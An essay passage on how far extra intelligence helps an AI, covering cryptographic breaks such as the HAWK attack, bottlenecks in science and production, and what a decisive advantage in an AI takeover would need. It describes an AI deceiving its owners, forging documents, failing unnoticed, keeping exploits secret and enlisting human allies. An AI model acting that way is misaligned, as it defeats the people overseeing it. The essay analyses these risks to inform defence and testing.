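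These theorems limit particular calculations done in particular ways. An AI might accept an approximate answer, use a different kind of operation, or reach its goal without the calculation. Limits that experts believe in but haven't proved can also turn out to be wrong. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, recalls that specialists widely thought multiplying two n-digit numbers required at least about n log n steps. In October 2026 an OpenAI model found a way to do it in slightly fewer.

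The difference between proven and believed limits matters for security. Many encryption systems use a secret key of 256 bits. If a trillion computers had each tried a trillion keys a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of the possible keys. No amount of intelligence makes that search practical. But a clever attacker would look for a shortcut instead of trying every key, and nobody has proved that the systems in everyday use have no shortcuts.

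An AI found such a shortcut in July 2026. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures, designed to resist even quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 running the model and prompted it to look for hard findings, not "low hanging fruit".

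Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. A little extra intelligence can therefore make an enormous difference when success depends on one idea that everybody else has missed. In hurricane forecasting, by contrast, far more sophisticated methods gained only a day. But one broken scheme doesn't show that the others will break, and HAWK was not yet in use.

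### When something else is scarce

Intelligence also achieves less when something else it needs is in short supply. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, borrowed a concept from economics and proposed asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more of it would achieve if everything else stayed the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

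Amodei argues that progress can also be limited by a lack of data, by the time cells and animals take to grow, by human institutions, and by the laws of physics. He still expected powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. This is his judgement, and he runs a company that sells AI. Even this optimistic forecast implies a speed-up of about ten times, far short of instant cures.

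Extra intelligence can help even when it can't speed up an experiment. Suppose a new drug takes one year to design and nine years to test, and one in ten drugs succeeds. An AI that designed drugs instantly would shorten the process by only a tenth. If it could also predict which drugs would work, the same laboratories and patients would yield ten times as many successful drugs, though each would still take nine years to test. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many obstacles over time, for instance by inventing faster laboratory methods.

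Physical production takes time. Even if robots built more robots fast enough to double their number every year, going from a million to a billion would take about ten years. A better design might shorten the doubling time, but people or machines would still have to mine the metal, generate the power and assemble the parts.

Law and the need for human cooperation would also slow an AI down. A company with a brilliant design for a power station still needs permits and investors, and its neighbours may sue. An AI that respects the law would face the same delays. One that doesn't might forge documents, bribe officials or deceive its owners, so the law would restrain it only if people noticed and stopped it. Regulation could therefore delay many of the benefits of AI while doing less to restrain a dangerous AI.

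Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). The scientists estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

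These are the scientists' own impressions, and a longer list of hypotheses could be a better list. Still, the survey is evidence against the idea that science lacks only intelligence. AI researchers face the same problem when they don't have enough computers for their experiments.

Sotala points out that an AI could begin with subjects that need few experiments. It could study mathematics and software security almost entirely from existing material, and learn a good deal about people from their online conversations. Physics would probably require new experiments. By this reasoning, an AI would gain power over software and information well before it gained comparable power over the physical world. Events in 2026 have fit that order so far. The Riemann hypothesis was proved and HAWK was broken, while scientists' queues for the laboratory got longer.

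### Unlimited power and enough power

People face all of these limits too. A general can't predict chaotic events any better than a machine can, and a government also has to wait for steel. An AI could therefore defeat us by doing sufficiently better than people within these limits, without overcoming them. This difference in ability is the decisive strategic advantage that many proponents of fast takeoff fear.

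*Limits of the Technological Singularity* expects machines to be only modestly better than people at prediction, but it grants that small advantages can win. A trader who can see the market five seconds further ahead than anyone else can dominate it. A chess player who finds a better move 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60 to 70 percent of games. Sotala cites psychologists who describe poker and warfare as activities in which good decisions reliably improve the odds but never guarantee the result.

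Whether such an advantage is decisive depends on what happens after a defeat. Suppose an AI has a 65 percent chance of winning each round of a conflict. If the side that wins most of 101 independent rounds prevails, the AI's chance of prevailing is above 99 percent. If people would shut it down after a single defeat and it has to win ten rounds in a row, its chance is about 1 percent. To have an even chance of surviving all ten, it would need about a 93 percent chance of winning each one.

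A modest lead could therefore be enough for an AI that can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, or that people can't switch off, while one that people watch closely and can easily stop would need to be far better than they are. So evidence about how quickly people detect an AI's failed attempts, and what they can do about them, is as relevant as evidence about its intelligence. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that agents could join in an unauthorised attack, but not that they could have kept control once people responded.

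The strength of the defenders matters too. Sotala and *Limits of the Technological Singularity* both note that people would fight a hostile AI with AI tools of their own. An AI that easily outwits unaided people might do much worse against people assisted by an only slightly weaker AI. The relevant comparison is therefore between the most capable AI and the best system its opponents can trust.

A discovery can also give an advantage if it is kept secret. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. If an AI had found a comparable flaw in a system that banks and armies rely on, and had told nobody, its users would have had no reason to replace it. In late November Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies were holding back important results on breaking codes.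 On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said the two companies had restricted access to such findings, which they believed posed no immediate threat to the public. People still control these discoveries, but AI is evidently beginning to produce knowledge that would be valuable in a conflict.

An AI that defeated humanity would also have to survive afterwards, and at present it would need people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres. The best evidence of how much an AI depends on people would be how much of this work machines can do without them. This dependence protects us only partly, because an AI might get people to do the work for it. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire with a few hundred Spaniards, but he also had many thousands of local allies, who had their own reasons to fight, and was helped by a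 smallpox epidemic he hadn't planned.

Scores in mathematics or programming don't measure most of this. A better test would be a long exercise in which AI attackers try to take over a realistic company or power grid while people with their own AI tools defend it. The organisers could record how often attackers get in unnoticed and whether defenders can regain control by physically disconnecting machines. Repeating the exercise with each new generation of models would show whether the attackers' advantage is growing.
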